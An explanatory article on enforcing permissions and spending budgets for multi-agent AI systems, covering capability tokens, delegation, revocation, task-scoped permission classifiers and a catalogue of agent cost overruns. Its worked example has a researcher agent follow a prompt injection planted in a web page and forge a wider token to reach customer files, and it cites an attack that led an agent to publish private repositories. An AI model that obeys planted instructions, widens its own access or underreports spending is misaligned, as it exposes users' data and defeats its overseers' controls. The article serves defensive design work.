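# Per-session permission and resource budgets for multi-agent AI systems

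## What a session, a permission and a budget are

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop with software tools. The model reads a task and proposes an action, such as a web search. A program carries out the action and returns the result, and the model proposes the next one. A multi-agent system puts several agents on one task. They can open private files, send messages and spend money without a person approving each step, so whoever deploys them must decide beforehand what each agent may access, how much the agents may spend in total and what records to keep. Older limits apply to a user account or a calendar month. Newer proposals apply limits to a single piece of work, but their proponents disagree about where to put the limit and who should enforce it.

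### From one request to many calls

Usually, an agent called the orchestrator divides the task and starts sub-agents, which each do a part. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a working example. The orchestrator, called the lead agent, plans the research and saves its plan. It starts sub-agents and gives each one an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and limits on what its task covers. The sub-agents search in parallel, each with its own context (the text that the model receives as input), and return their findings. The lead agent combines these and may start more sub-agents if something is missing.

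Early versions of Anthropic's system sometimes started 50 sub-agents for a simple query, so Anthropic wrote rules of thumb into the prompt: one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls for simple fact-finding, and more than ten sub-agents for complex research. A model may not follow this advice, so a strict limit needs an enforcement point, meaning software outside the model that allows or refuses each action.

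The work consists of model calls and tool calls. In a model call, an agent's context goes to a language model, which returns text or a proposed action. In a tool call, a program carries out the proposed action. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) defines a tool invocation as any request through a model that makes an outside system read, write, compute or transmit something, including low-risk reads. The paper argues for checking each invocation instead of giving one broad approval when the agent starts.

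A session is all the work for one task, from the first model call to the last, including every sub-agent's calls. Some authors call this a "run" or "trace". The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the session acts. Surapani and colleagues also use the word for the agents and tools. A permission is the right to perform a named operation on a named resource. A budget is a quantity that goes down with use, such as tokens, tool calls, seconds or dollars. An agent delegates when it passes some of its permissions or budget to another agent.

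In an example session, agents research a market, write a report and email it. The principal, a small company, gives the orchestrator a budget of 100,000 tokens and $5, and permission to search the web, read one customer folder and email one address. The orchestrator starts a researcher, an analyst and a writer. The researcher needs the web but not the customer folder. The analyst needs the folder. The writer needs the other two agents' findings and, if it is to send the report itself, permission to email the address. All three need tokens, but nobody knows yet how many.

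A session budget is one of several layers of spending limits. *Agent cost governance and continuous optimization*, AWS's guidance for its cloud customers, calls for budgets per reasoning cycle, per task and per day, with automatic cutoffs. A daily cap alone would let one runaway session use up the money for every other session that day.

### What a loop costs

Model providers charge by the token, a fragment of text about the size of a short word, and they charge more for tokens that the model generates than for tokens that it reads. For a whole session:

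session cost = sum over all calls of (input tokens × input price + output tokens × output price)

The input term is the one that gets out of hand. A model call is stateless, so the program around the model has to send the whole context again every time. Suppose that each step of a loop adds 2,000 tokens and that the model rereads everything before it. Step 1 reads 2,000 tokens, step 2 reads 4,000, step 50 reads 100,000, and the 50 steps together read

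2,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 50) = 2,000 × 50 × 51 / 2 = 2.55 million tokens

from a context that holds only 100,000 at the end. A hundred steps read 10.1 million. Doubling the length of the loop roughly quadruples the reading.

The number of steps an agent can take in the market-research session depends on which tokens count. If the 100,000 tokens cover everything the model reads, a single agent in this loop runs out in its tenth step, since it reads 90,000 tokens in nine steps and 110,000 in ten. If they cover only new tokens, the agent gets all 50 steps. Counting everything the model reads makes 100,000 a very tight limit. Park, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses*, measured about 12,800 tokens of standing instructions and tool descriptions in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Every call sends those again, so eight calls would exceed the limit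 even without any task content.

Providers soften the bill by caching, which means storing the processed context and charging much less to reread it. Park and colleagues therefore split the cost of a call into four parts:

C = p_r R + p_w W + p_u U + p_o O

Here R is the number of tokens the model reads from the cache, W the number the call writes to it, U the number of fresh input tokens that bypass it, and O the number of output tokens; each p is the matching price. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, the listed prices per million tokens are $2.20 for fresh input, $2.75 for cache writes, $0.11 for cache reads and $11 for output, including a 10% surcharge for regional hosting. At those prices, the input to the 50-step loop costs about $0.54 with caching. Without caching, it costs $5.61 and exceeds the $5 limit in step 48.

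Caching lowers the price of rereading but doesn't change the shape of the curve. In the longest sessions that Park and colleagues analysed, cache reads made up as much as 73% of the cost. Among sessions with similar context sizes, those with more tool calls cost 1.6 to 26 times as much, because each tool call brings another model call and another full reading of the context. Limiting the size of each prompt doesn't cap the total either, because a session can stay under the limit on every call and make more calls. *Beyond Token Savings* (2026), a study of methods for shortening contexts, therefore separates the largest single prompt from the sum over all calls.

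Sub-agents reduce rereading because each one starts with a short context. Five agents that take ten steps each read 550,000 tokens in total, while one agent that takes 50 steps reads 2.55 million. In practice, multi-agent systems still use more tokens than single agents, because developers use the extra agents to search more. Anthropic reported in June 2025 that a single agent used about 4 times as many tokens as a chat and a multi-agent system about 15 times as many, though these figures are now old.

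Nobody can set the right budget in advance with much confidence either. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models on 500 programming problems, with four attempts per model at each problem. For the same model and problem, the most expensive run cost about twice as much as the cheapest on average, and the largest gap was 30-fold. Accuracy peaked at moderate cost, and in the expensive runs the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. When the models estimated their own consumption in advance, all tended to underestimate it, and the correlation between estimated and actual consumption never exceeded 0.39.

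Those models date from 2025 and the tasks were all programming, so the exact multiples may not hold for a market report, but consumption is still hard to predict. *TokenCast* (2026), a method for forecasting consumption during a run, has to predict both how many calls remain and how long the input to each will be, and each step adds to the input of later calls. A limit fixed in advance will therefore sometimes stop sound work before it is finished.

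### Why a permission can be copied and a budget cannot

The analyst can read the customer folder a hundred times and still have the same permission to read it. The orchestrator can also copy that permission safely. If it gives all three sub-agents read access to the folder, none of them can reach anything outside it. Copying is safe because of attenuation, the rule that a delegated permission may be narrower than the original but never wider. Surapani and colleagues likewise describe well-formed delegation as authority that can only shrink as it passes from the person to the tool.

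If the orchestrator copies the $5 budget to three sub-agents, however, the session can spend $15, three times what the company agreed to, even if each sub-agent stays within its own limit. Delegation must therefore transfer the budget, so that the orchestrator gives up whatever the sub-agent receives. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) builds this rule into a library for the Rust programming language. Splitting a budget uses up the original and produces two smaller budgets that add up to it, and the compiler rejects any program that copies a budget or spends it after handing it on.

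The difference also affects the information an enforcement point needs. It can decide whether the writer may email an address from the request and the writer's permissions, but deciding whether the writer may spend another 20 cents depends on how much the researcher and the analyst have already spent. That requires a ledger, a shared record of what the session has spent and reserved. Claude Code makes the same distinction. According to Anthropic's documentation, each sub-agent has its own context, tool access and permissions, but its requests count toward the same usage limits as the main conversation. A research sub-agent might have read-only access, as in the example in Anthropic's *How and when to use subagents in Claude Code*, while another running beside it can write.

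The distinction between permissions and budgets is not always clear. Permission to email a client's address doesn't limit the number of emails. Three agents with that permission could send the client three hundred messages without exceeding it, so a company that wants only one email sent has to add a limit of one, which is a budget. Permissions that look harmless alone can also cause problems together. An agent that may read the customer folder and search the web could put customers' names into a search query. Attenuation doesn't prevent this or the repeated emails. Surapani and colleagues list aggregation bounds, which limit what separately permitted actions may add up to, among the field's main unresolved gaps.

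### Sixty-three overruns

Khan also catalogued 63 confirmed incidents, from 2023 to April 2026, in which agents ran up costs that their users had not intended. They come from public reports that users and developers filed on GitHub, where many open-source projects keep their code. From a set of popular agent projects, Khan kept the 21 that either offered a cost limit or had a report of runaway spending, then searched their reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway". Of 167 candidates, 110 met the criteria: the 63 incidents, 28 gaps that maintainers acknowledged, 14 requests for a budget feature and 5 borderline cases.

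The sums are mostly modest. The largest loss was about $2,150, for one user. Another spent $235 in four days on Claude Code, which had fallen into a loop while compacting its own context. Khan sorts all 110 entries, not only the 63 incidents, by what drove the cost:

| Kind of failure | Entries |
|---|---|
| Retry loops | 27 |
| Spending that users cannot properly observe | 22 |
| Contexts that grow without limit | 13 |
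| Storage that multiplies costs | 13 |
| No working overall budget in the framework | 12 |
| Delegation to several sub-agents | 11 |
| Settings that the software silently drops | 6 |
| Images and other media that inflate the input | 6 |

The delegation entries are examples of the copying problem in real software, where several sub-agents check the same balance before any of them has recorded its spending. Khan also reproduced this race in an experiment. The ranking deserves little weight because agreement was only moderate when a second person sorted the entries independently (a Cohen's kappa of 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), partly because one incident often has more than one cause. The two raters agreed far better, at 0.837, on whether an entry was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's statement or a feature request. But the number 63 comes from a different labelling,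 which Khan calls an editorial grouping, so it is safer to read it as "about sixty".

This data can't be used to estimate how often the failure occurs, since Khan selected projects partly because they showed it and nobody counted the sessions that finished within their limits. The data also leaves out closed products and reports in languages other than English. The yearly counts (18, 25, 52, then 15 for the first months of 2026) don't establish a trend either, because the number of agent projects grew over the same years.

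To test the selection, Khan drew a second sample of 20 projects by popularity alone, read 186 of their reports and found candidate cases in 12 projects. One person did all the coding. This is decent evidence that the problem recurs across well-known projects, but it does not show what share of sessions overrun. Khan notes that no case in the catalogue shows an overrun stopped before a user had paid, though a collection of complaints is unlikely to include such a case. The catalogue covers accidents, so attacks that deliberately run up a victim's bill would be additional.

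### Where to put the limit

Five views compete on how to impose limits on a session, though one system can combine several of them:

- Write the limits into the credential that an agent presents, so that a tool can refuse any request that goes beyond them.
- Have a trusted component derive the permissions from the task, so that the session starts with what the task needs and little else.
- Divide the resources by explicit contract before work starts, so that each sub-agent has a stated result to deliver and a stated amount to consume.
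- Meter the whole session as it runs, and slow it or stop it when the total nears the limit.
- Charge for actions that nobody can undo, such as sending the email, and leave the work leading up to them comparatively free.

They differ on practical questions. Who tracks the total when the researcher, the analyst and the writer all spend at once? If an agent faces no penalty for asking for a larger budget or a wider permission, what stops it from overstating its needs, and who would notice if it reported less than it used? How should the orchestrator divide $5 among three agents before anyone knows which part of the work will be expensive? After the report is sent, what must the record contain for the company to establish which agent sent it, on whose authority and at what cost?

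## Limits written into the credential an agent carries

Suppose the researcher in the market-research session opens a web page containing a hidden instruction to fetch the customer list. This is a prompt injection, text planted in an agent's input that the model treats as an instruction. The orchestrator may have told the researcher to stay out of the customer folder, but the model may follow the web page instead. If the researcher's credential covers only web search, the request will still fail, because the file store requires a credential that covers the folder.

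A capability token is an unforgeable credential that carries the permissions its holder may use. Under the rule of attenuation, a delegated token can grant no more than the token it came from. If every delegated token obeys this rule, a sub-agent cannot exceed its grant, even if it makes a mistake, is attacked or is taken over by an outsider. Ordinary software can check this by verifying signatures and comparing permissions, without predicting what the model will do.

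### From capabilities to macaroons

*Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026), a proposed internet standard, traces the idea to Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn, who introduced capabilities as unforgeable tokens of authority in 1966. In 1975 Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege, under which a program should have only the permissions its job requires. The operating system of a single computer can keep capabilities where programs cannot tamper with them, but a token on the web is a string of characters that anyone can copy or edit, so cryptography has to make it unforgeable.

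Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014), in *Macaroons*, did this with HMAC, a function that combines a secret key and a message into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key or work backwards from the code to the key. A service with a secret key K creates a token, and each restriction adds a link to a chain:

T₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)
T₁ = HMAC(T₀, "folder = customers")
T₂ = HMAC(T₁, "operation = read")

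The token lists the identifier and both restrictions but includes only the last code, T₂. Its holder can add a third restriction by using T₂ as the next key. Removing "operation = read" would require T₁, which the holder doesn't have. The service recomputes the chain from K and checks the request against every restriction. *CAPMAS* (2026), a design for multi-agent systems, uses macaroons in this way. An orchestrator limits a macaroon to one domain, "Projects", and gives it to a manager agent. The manager makes it read-only and passes it to a database agent. Neither the orchestrator nor the manager contacts a server to add its restriction.

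Checking a macaroon requires K, but anyone who has K can also create new tokens. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, therefore treats every verifier as a potential forger. Having K is harmless when a service checks only the tokens it issued. But if the company wanted one macaroon to work at the search provider, the file store and the email provider, all three would need the same key, and the search provider could grant itself permission to send the company's email. Birgisson and colleagues acknowledged that older systems based on public-key signatures didn't have this problem, and claimed only that macaroons were faster and easier to adopt than those systems.

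### Tying an agent to a person

A service also needs to know whose agent it is dealing with. South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, build on OAuth 2.0, the standard that lets a user give a calendar app access to an airline booking, and on OpenID Connect, which adds information about who the user is. They propose three linked tokens:

- The user's ID token identifies the person, exactly as in an ordinary login.
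- The agent-ID token identifies the agent and can describe its capabilities, its limitations and its relationships to other AI systems.
- The delegation token authorises the agent to act for the person, who signs it. It refers to the other two tokens, sets an expiry time or gives an address for checking revocation, and can state the agent's goal, the limits on its scope and where to send logs.

A service checks all three before it grants access. It cannot check a limit that exists only in a prompt or in the company's own software. South and colleagues give the example of a text-only agent that logs in to a medical portal with a physician's ordinary credentials. The portal was designed for users who can watch a specialist's video assessment, so nobody notices that the agent made its diagnosis without it.

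They also distinguish the tasks an agent may perform, such as drafting a financial report, from the resources it may use, such as a directory. They recommend enforcing resource limits in a structured, machine-readable language, so that even a tricked agent cannot reach anything outside the listed resources. They recommend treating task limits mostly as guidance, because a phrase like "sensitive data" can mean different things in different contexts. *Position* (2025), a later version of the paper for a machine-learning conference, concedes that relying on OpenID Connect means repeated sign-ins and concentrates private information with identity providers. It also reports the objection that small developers may find the arrangement too cumbersome and prefer improvised solutions.

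The framework mainly covers how a person passes permissions to an agent. In the market-research session, the orchestrator must also pass narrower permissions to three sub-agents, possibly several times a minute.

### How an attenuating token works

Niyikiza's proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes technical standards for the internet. The latest version, 01, is dated 15 June 2026 and expires on 17 December. Its header marks it as intended to become a standard, but the IETF's tracker lists it as an individual submission, and no IETF group has adopted it. *Agent Delegation Chain* (2026), a parallel Internet-Draft, takes the same approach and is intended to converge with Niyikiza's draft.

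The draft replaces the shared secret with pairs of keys. Each agent keeps a private key for signing, and anyone can check its signatures with the matching public key. The company's authorization server signs a root token, which sets the maximum for the whole session. It contains:

- the orchestrator's public key, which identifies the holder
- the tools that the holder may call
- constraints on the arguments of each call
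- the number of times that holders have passed the authority on (zero for a root token) and the maximum number allowed
- the times of issue and expiry

A constraint can require an exact value, a number within a range or a member of a list, among other forms. If a tool has no constraints, the holder may call it with any arguments. Once a token constrains one argument, it must list every argument that the call may contain. For example, the session's root token can fix the recipient of an email and list the subject and text fields with any value allowed. If an agent adds a "bcc" field to copy in a stranger, the call is refused because the token doesn't list that field.

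The customer folder is harder to specify because no core constraint covers "anything in this folder", so the token has to list each file. Niyikiza sketches an extension for folders, but any enforcement point that doesn't support it must refuse the call. Suppose the folder holds two files and the root token lists both.

At 10:05 the orchestrator derives a token for the researcher. Its software selects web search from the root token's tools, caps results at 20, shortens the lifetime and raises the depth from 0 to 1. It inserts the researcher's public key and a hash of the root token, a short fingerprint that would change if anyone altered the root token. It then signs the result with the orchestrator's private key. The software does all this without contacting the authorization server.

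Ten minutes later the researcher follows the planted instruction, and its software creates a token for itself that includes the customer files:

| | Root token | Researcher's token | Widened token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signer | Company's server | Orchestrator | Researcher |
| Web search | No limits | Any query, at most 20 results | Any query, at most 20 results |
| Customer files | Two named files | None | Two named files |
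| Email | One address, any subject and text | None | None |
| Depth (maximum) | 0 (2) | 1 (2) | 2 (2) |
| Expiry | 11:00 | 10:20 | 10:20 |

The researcher presents all three tokens to the file store, whose enforcement point needs only the company server's public key to check them. It verifies the root token with that key, the researcher's token with the orchestrator's key, which it finds in the root token, and the widened token with the researcher's key. All three signatures are valid. It then compares each token with the one before it. The depth rises by one each time and stays within the maximum, and no token outlives its parent. But the widened token lists the customer files and its parent doesn't, so the enforcement point refuses the request. The general rule is

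C(child) ⊆ C(parent)

where C is the set of calls that a token authorises. It makes no difference that the root token covers the files, because the enforcement point compares each token with its immediate parent. The researcher could try to derive a token directly from the root token, but it would need the orchestrator's private key to sign it. If it edited its existing token instead, the orchestrator's signature would no longer match. Raising the limit of 20 search results to 50 would fail the same comparison as adding a tool.

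The hash keeps the token within its session. If the orchestrator runs a second session with similar permissions, it holds two root tokens under the same key. Without the hash, someone could attach the researcher's token to the other root token and move the researcher's work into the wrong session.

For each call, the researcher's software also signs a proof containing the tool's name, the exact arguments and the time, so someone who has only copied the tokens cannot use them. Madden (2026), commenting on the draft on an IETF mailing list, asked what would stop a sub-agent from reusing its parent's token, which it receives along with its own. With macaroons, the sub-agent never receives the code it would need to reuse the parent's token. Niyikiza (2026) replied that the parent token is useless without the parent's private key, and that the orchestrator has to keep its own authority so that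 it can keep delegating. The reply is sound if the agents keep their keys separate, which the draft assumes but cannot enforce. If one program stores all four agents' keys, an attacker who breaks into that program also gets the orchestrator's permissions.

The guarantee depends on the comparison of permissions, which is also the newest part of the design. Niyikiza reports that automated checking found no counterexample with up to 8 constraints and 8 values, though the formal verification isn't finished. Niyikiza's company, Tenuo, has built a working implementation. This is reasonable early evidence that the rules are consistent, but it comes from the person who proposed them and doesn't show how real agents perform under them.

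The rules also block some harmless requests. If a parent token allows every address except three, for example, its holder cannot derive a token that allows just one of the permitted addresses, even though that token would be narrower, because the draft doesn't list that pair of constraints as valid. A maximum depth is useful because every extra link adds another agent whose choices the enforcement point has to trust. But if the maximum is too low, Niyikiza warns, developers may hand a broad token to a sub-agent because they cannot derive a narrow one.

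### What a valid token still allows

None of this stops an agent from misusing a permission it is supposed to have. The writer can still send the client a false report, or too many emails. Niyikiza lists this among the threats the tokens don't address, since they don't restrict which permitted calls an agent makes, in what order or how often. A token verified offline also cannot enforce a limit on total spending, because the enforcement point doesn't check the session's ledger.

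Dividing the tools among the sub-agents helps partly. The analyst can read the customer files but cannot search or send email, and the writer can send email but cannot open the files. An attacker who controls only one of them cannot both read the customer list and send it out. However, the analyst has to give its findings to the writer, and if those findings include customers' names, the writer can put them in the report without breaking any rule in its token. The tokens control tool calls but not what the agents write to each other.

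Argument constraints also work much better for some arguments than for others. A company that wants its report to reach one client can fix the recipient's address exactly. Search queries are much harder to constrain. In the draft's example, an agent may search an index only for "public filings" or "public releases", which would be useless to a researcher who doesn't yet know what to look for. The alternative is to allow every query, including one that contains a customer's name. The report's text presents the same choice, because nobody can specify the permitted text before the report is written.

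South and colleagues recognise this problem, arguing that structured languages suit resources that someone can list but are much less suitable for open-ended tasks. They suggest that a language model translate the user's plain-language wishes into structured rules for the user to approve, which leaves open how to choose the right permissions. A token can very reliably restrict an agent to emailing one address, but deciding what the client should see requires judging the email's content, so a company that cares about this needs another check before the email goes out.

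### Cancelling a token early

Suppose the company discovers at 10:06 that someone has stolen the researcher's private key. The token remains valid until 10:20, and an enforcement point that works offline cannot learn of the theft. Niyikiza leaves revocation (cancelling a token before it expires) out of the draft and calls this trade-off inherent in offline verification. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a survey of the field, lists offline revocation as an open problem.

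Systems that contact a server can react to a theft sooner. OAuth, which *AIP* describes as the most widely deployed authorization framework, has an extension called token exchange. Each time an agent delegates, it requests a narrower token from the authorization server, which sets the limits. A2A, Google's protocol for communication between agents, supports token exchange. The server can refuse further exchanges as soon as it is notified of a theft, but delegation also stops whenever the server is unavailable.

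*AgentCap* (2026), a research design, combines the two approaches. Agents derive and sign narrower tokens themselves, and rules specify which types of agent may delegate to which and how deep each chain may go. On each call, the enforcement point checks every link for revocation, from the last token back to the first. It does not reuse earlier results, so a revocation takes effect at the next call if the enforcement point's revocation records are up to date.

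| Design | Who narrows the token | What the verifier needs | How to cancel early |
|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | Authorization server | A token from that server | Server refuses the next exchange |
| Macaroons | Holder | The secret key | Require fresh proof from a revocation service |
| Niyikiza's draft | Holder | The issuer's public key | Not specified |
| *AgentCap* | Holder | The issuer's public key and current revocation records | Revoke any link in the chain |

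Defenders of offline tokens reply that a token that expires soon enough hardly needs revoking. Birgisson and colleagues made this point about macaroons, which take so little computation to create that they can expire within seconds. Niyikiza recommends that a root token last as long as the task and that a tool call's token last about as long as the call. Short lifetimes add little overhead here, because the orchestrator can issue replacements without contacting a server.

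The reply is persuasive for the researcher. If a thief makes one call every five seconds, the 14 minutes left on the stolen token allow 168 searches, while a one-minute token allows at most 12. Neither token lets the thief open a customer file. The orchestrator can cut off the researcher by not renewing its token, but someone has to notice the theft first. If the orchestrator keeps issuing tokens for the stolen key, the thief can keep using them, however quickly each one expires.

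The argument is less persuasive for the orchestrator, whose root token has to last for the whole session. If someone steals the orchestrator's key at 10:06, the thief has 54 minutes to use any tool the root token allows and to issue new tokens to other agents. The company could stop this by replacing the server's signing key, but that would also end every other session that depends on the key. A shorter-lived root token would reduce the damage, but the orchestrator would have to renew it with the server, and a long session could fail halfway through if the server were down.

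Short lifetimes also do little for the email, since a single call can do the damage. In the draft, the signed proof that accompanies a call stays usable for about a minute, so someone who intercepts it could repeat the call. Repeating a search is harmless, but for actions with side effects, including sending an email, Niyikiza requires the enforcement point to record which proofs it has accepted. If several servers handle email, they need to share that record. Since the email provider has to keep the record up to date anyway, it could check for revocations at the same time. Searches and file reads happen far more often and can rely on expiry alone.

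## Permissions chosen for each task by a trusted component

A capability token can restrict an agent to a list of permissions, but someone still has to choose them. Companies often choose once, when they deploy the agent, and include everything its role might require. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) gives the example of a coding assistant that logs in to GitHub with a broad access token. The token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can change data, in every repository the user can reach, but summarising the open issues in one repository takes only two read-only tools. Attackers can exploit the extra access. In one reported attack, an instruction planted in a public repository led an agent to read its user's private repositories and publish them.

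The alternative is to choose permissions separately for each task. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, argues that companies based employees' permissions on job roles because setting them for each task would have meant changing each person's access by hand. An agent's task arrives as text, so a program can read it and grant only the permissions it needs, probably in under a second. This prevents even a highly capable or deceptive agent from misusing the credentials that the program withholds.

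The program has to run outside the agent, because an agent that has followed a planted instruction would request whatever permissions that instruction requires. It also has to run separately for each sub-agent, because a single policy for the whole task cannot give two agents different permissions. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) identifies this gap in current coding agents.

### Three checks before the work starts

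In Noyan's design, an agent receives a permission only if three sources agree:

- The role ceiling lists the most that any task from a given department may have.
- The classifier, a small language model, reads the task description and estimates how likely the task is to need each permission. A risky permission requires a higher estimate than a harmless one.
- The prohibitions are fixed rules against dangerous combinations, which Noyan derived from the company's written policy.

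Suppose the market-research session runs in the data and analytics department of Noyan's fictional company, and the customer records are in a database. One rule removes external email from any task that can read the database, and another removes web requests. Both exempt this department because the policy mentions analysts who fetch outside data and email reports to customers. If engineers ran the same session, the role ceiling would withhold email and the rules would remove web access. If the company had uploaded the records as files instead, a third rule would remove web access for every department.

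Noyan tested the design on 600 task descriptions that a language model had written for the fictional company. Each is labelled with the smallest set of permissions it needs, out of 15. Independent experts who relabelled the tasks agreed almost perfectly (a Cohen's kappa of 0.967). Noyan trained the classifier on 500 tasks and tested it on the other 100, alongside a simple word-frequency method and Claude Haiku 4.5, a small general-purpose model from Anthropic that saw only six examples. The test compared lists of permissions with the labels, and no agent carried out any of the tasks.

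| | Word frequency | Trained classifier | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks with an over-grant | 33% | 23% | 42% |
| Tasks with an under-grant | 43% | 21% | 11% |
| Average excess risk per task | 0.95 | 0.63 | 1.12 |

An over-grant gives a task a permission it does not need, and an under-grant withholds one that it does. The last row totals the unneeded permissions, weighted 3 for the riskiest kind, 2 for the middle kind and 1 for the safest. Noyan prefers the trained classifier because an over-grant gives an attacker something to use, while an under-grant only stops work. For a company that wants the report finished, Haiku's 11% under-grant rate may matter more. Noyan calls Haiku a frontier model, but it no longer is one, so the comparison is little evidence of how well the strongest current models would choose permissions.

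### What the exposure figure rewards

Noyan's main result is a reduction in exposure. Granting all 15 permissions scores 31 points on the same risk scale (four permissions count 3 points each, eight count 2 and three count 1). The role ceiling alone removed 8.65 points per task, or 27.9%, and adding the classifier raised the total to 26.15 points, or 84.4%. Few companies would give every agent all 15 permissions, so the role ceiling is a more realistic baseline. The classifier removed 78.3% of the points that remained under that ceiling, which is a large gain over ordinary role-based access.

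The exposure score counts every permission removed, including those the task needed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. When Noyan applied the prohibitions without their departmental exemptions, the score rose from 84.4% to 85.0%, but the share of tasks missing a needed permission also rose, from 23% to 28%.

The published figures also imply a maximum score for a system that makes no wrongful denials. At these settings, the classifier alone left 4.89 points per task in place, of which 0.53 were unnecessary. The tasks therefore needed at least 4.36 points on average, so such a system could remove at most about 86% of the exposure. A system could score higher only by denying permissions that tasks need, which supports Surapani and colleagues' argument that least-privilege methods should also be judged on false denials and the burden on users.

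Noyan set a standard for both kinds of error before running the experiments. To be fit to block real tasks, a system should under-grant on fewer than 10% of them and have a precision of at least 0.90, meaning that about nine in ten of the permissions it grants are needed. No setting met both conditions; the strictest reached a precision of 0.941 but under-granted on 27% of tasks. Noyan estimates that using a fixed list of approved cases to decide on external email would have given a precision of 0.940 and an under-grant rate of 18%. With only 100 test tasks, an observed under-grant rate of 21% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 14% to 30%, but even 14% is above the 10% limit.

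The prohibitions had no effect while the classifier was in place, because it never let a forbidden combination through. Noyan then removed the classifier, to imitate an attacker who had bypassed it, and applied the prohibitions to the role ceilings. The prohibitions cut exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments, but they also blocked 57 legitimate tasks. Of these, 56 would never have used both parts of the forbidden pair and were blocked because the role ceiling contained both. Noyan concludes that software should check combinations while the agent works, but did not test this.

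The test also used only legitimate task descriptions, and Noyan expects the classifier to grant too many permissions when an attacker has altered the description. This matters more with several agents, because text planted online could reach the classifier through the orchestrator. Noyan treats the orchestrator as trusted, but in the market-research session it is a language model that reads what the researcher found online and then describes the writer's task.

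### Using a permission and needing it

AuthBench, a benchmark that Yan and colleagues published in 2026, tests whether models can work out the permissions for a coding task before it starts. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) reports that even frontier models both withheld access that the task required and granted access that it did not require.

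Better training data is hard to get. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) points out that a record of past work lists the files an agent opened, even if the agent needed only one of them. The paper instead trains models on written procedures that state what each step requires. This raised the precision of the file permissions one model gave its sub-agents from 35.4% to 59.5%, but the model still granted many permissions that the sub-agents didn't need.

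Luo, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, find out by experiment instead. They run an agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment that they can reset, then take a tool away and see whether the agent still finishes:

need for a tool = P(success with the tool) − P(success without it)

In one task, the agent has to find a failed release in logs and file a bug report. With every tool available, the agent used the command line in 31% of runs, so a method based on how often a tool is used would keep it. Removing it made no measurable difference, because the agent read a copy of the logs in cloud storage. Removing the tool that reads cloud files cut the success rate from 93% to 5%.

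Nobody can test every combination of tools, so Luo and colleagues train a model on 512 sandbox runs per benchmark to predict the results of untested combinations. They group similar tasks into roles, about seven on average, each with its own short list of tools. A separate program reads only the task description and assigns a role. When the role is unclear, the program grants the tools that the two most likely roles share and asks the user about the others. This happened in 6.8% of sessions.

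Across 325 tasks, the average number of tools fell from 45.7 to 9.9. The success rate fell from 79.4% to 78.2%, a difference that could be due to chance. Luo and colleagues also ran 486 prompt-injection attacks. The agent carried out at least one high-risk action in 58.2% of the attacks when it had full access and in 6.1% when it had the reduced roles.

This is stronger evidence than Noyan's because agents did the work and faced attacks. It suggests that a component can withhold most tools with little loss of performance when the tasks resemble those it has seen. But the environments were simulated, the four models dated from 2024, and every test used a single agent. The method also only selects tools, so it could decide whether the analyst may read files but not which folder the analyst may read from.

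Testing against a list of correct permissions is difficult because a task may have more than one correct set. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) examines the permission tables that Google and Microsoft publish. For 29.8% to 33.3% of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and for 3.2% of Google tasks, any of several minimal sets of permissions would be sufficient, and each allows different operations. A classifier could therefore choose an adequate set and still be marked wrong. An agent that is refused a permission may also change its plan and carry on, a possibility that *Aletheia* (2026) allows for when it tests coding agents' permissions by rerunning a task without them. Some of Noyan's under-grants might therefore have done no harm, but finding out how many would require running the tasks.

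### Permissions that depend on earlier events

Some permissions cannot be settled at the start because they depend on what the agent has already done. For *FAVA* (2027, circulated from July 2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues collected the instruction files that software developers write for coding agents. Rules about order, such as a ban on committing code before running the tests, appeared in 90% of the projects. More than 40% had nested conditions, such as allowing internet access only for a particular service.

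In their system, a language model turns the task description into a structured record of the data, actions and conditions involved. Ordinary software converts the record into a graph showing where data comes from and where it goes. Before each action with outside effects, a solver tests the graph against the company's rules. A solver is a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold. The software adds each new event to the graph, so an email that was allowed at the start can become forbidden once the agent has read a confidential file.

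For the market-research session, the company could write a rule that no step may both

- carry customer data, and
- send external email.

The analyst's findings are labeled "customer data" because they come from the customer folder, and the writer's report inherits the label. The rule would catch the leak of customers' names that capability tokens miss, but it could also stop the whole session. Zhang and colleagues do not accept a language model's summary as proof that the sensitive data is gone, so the company would need either a trusted program to remove the data or an explicit exception for this report.

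They tested the system on 801 cases and report that 90.5% of its decisions were correct. The breakdown is much less flattering:

| Test set | Harmful cases blocked | Harmless cases allowed |
|---|---|---|
| OctoBench | 196 of 201 | 1 of 16 |
| OpenAgentSafety | 301 of 303 | 2 of 56 |
| ActPlane, public cases | 20 of 20 | 15 of 15 |
| ActPlane, recorded events | 114 of 114 | 76 of 76 |
| Total | 631 of 638 | 94 of 163 |

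On the first two sets, the system allowed 3 of the 72 harmless cases. It made 500 correct decisions out of 576, compared with 504 for a rule that refused everything. Its perfect score on the largest ActPlane set is also less informative than it looks, because the benchmark supplies labelled evidence of the earlier events.

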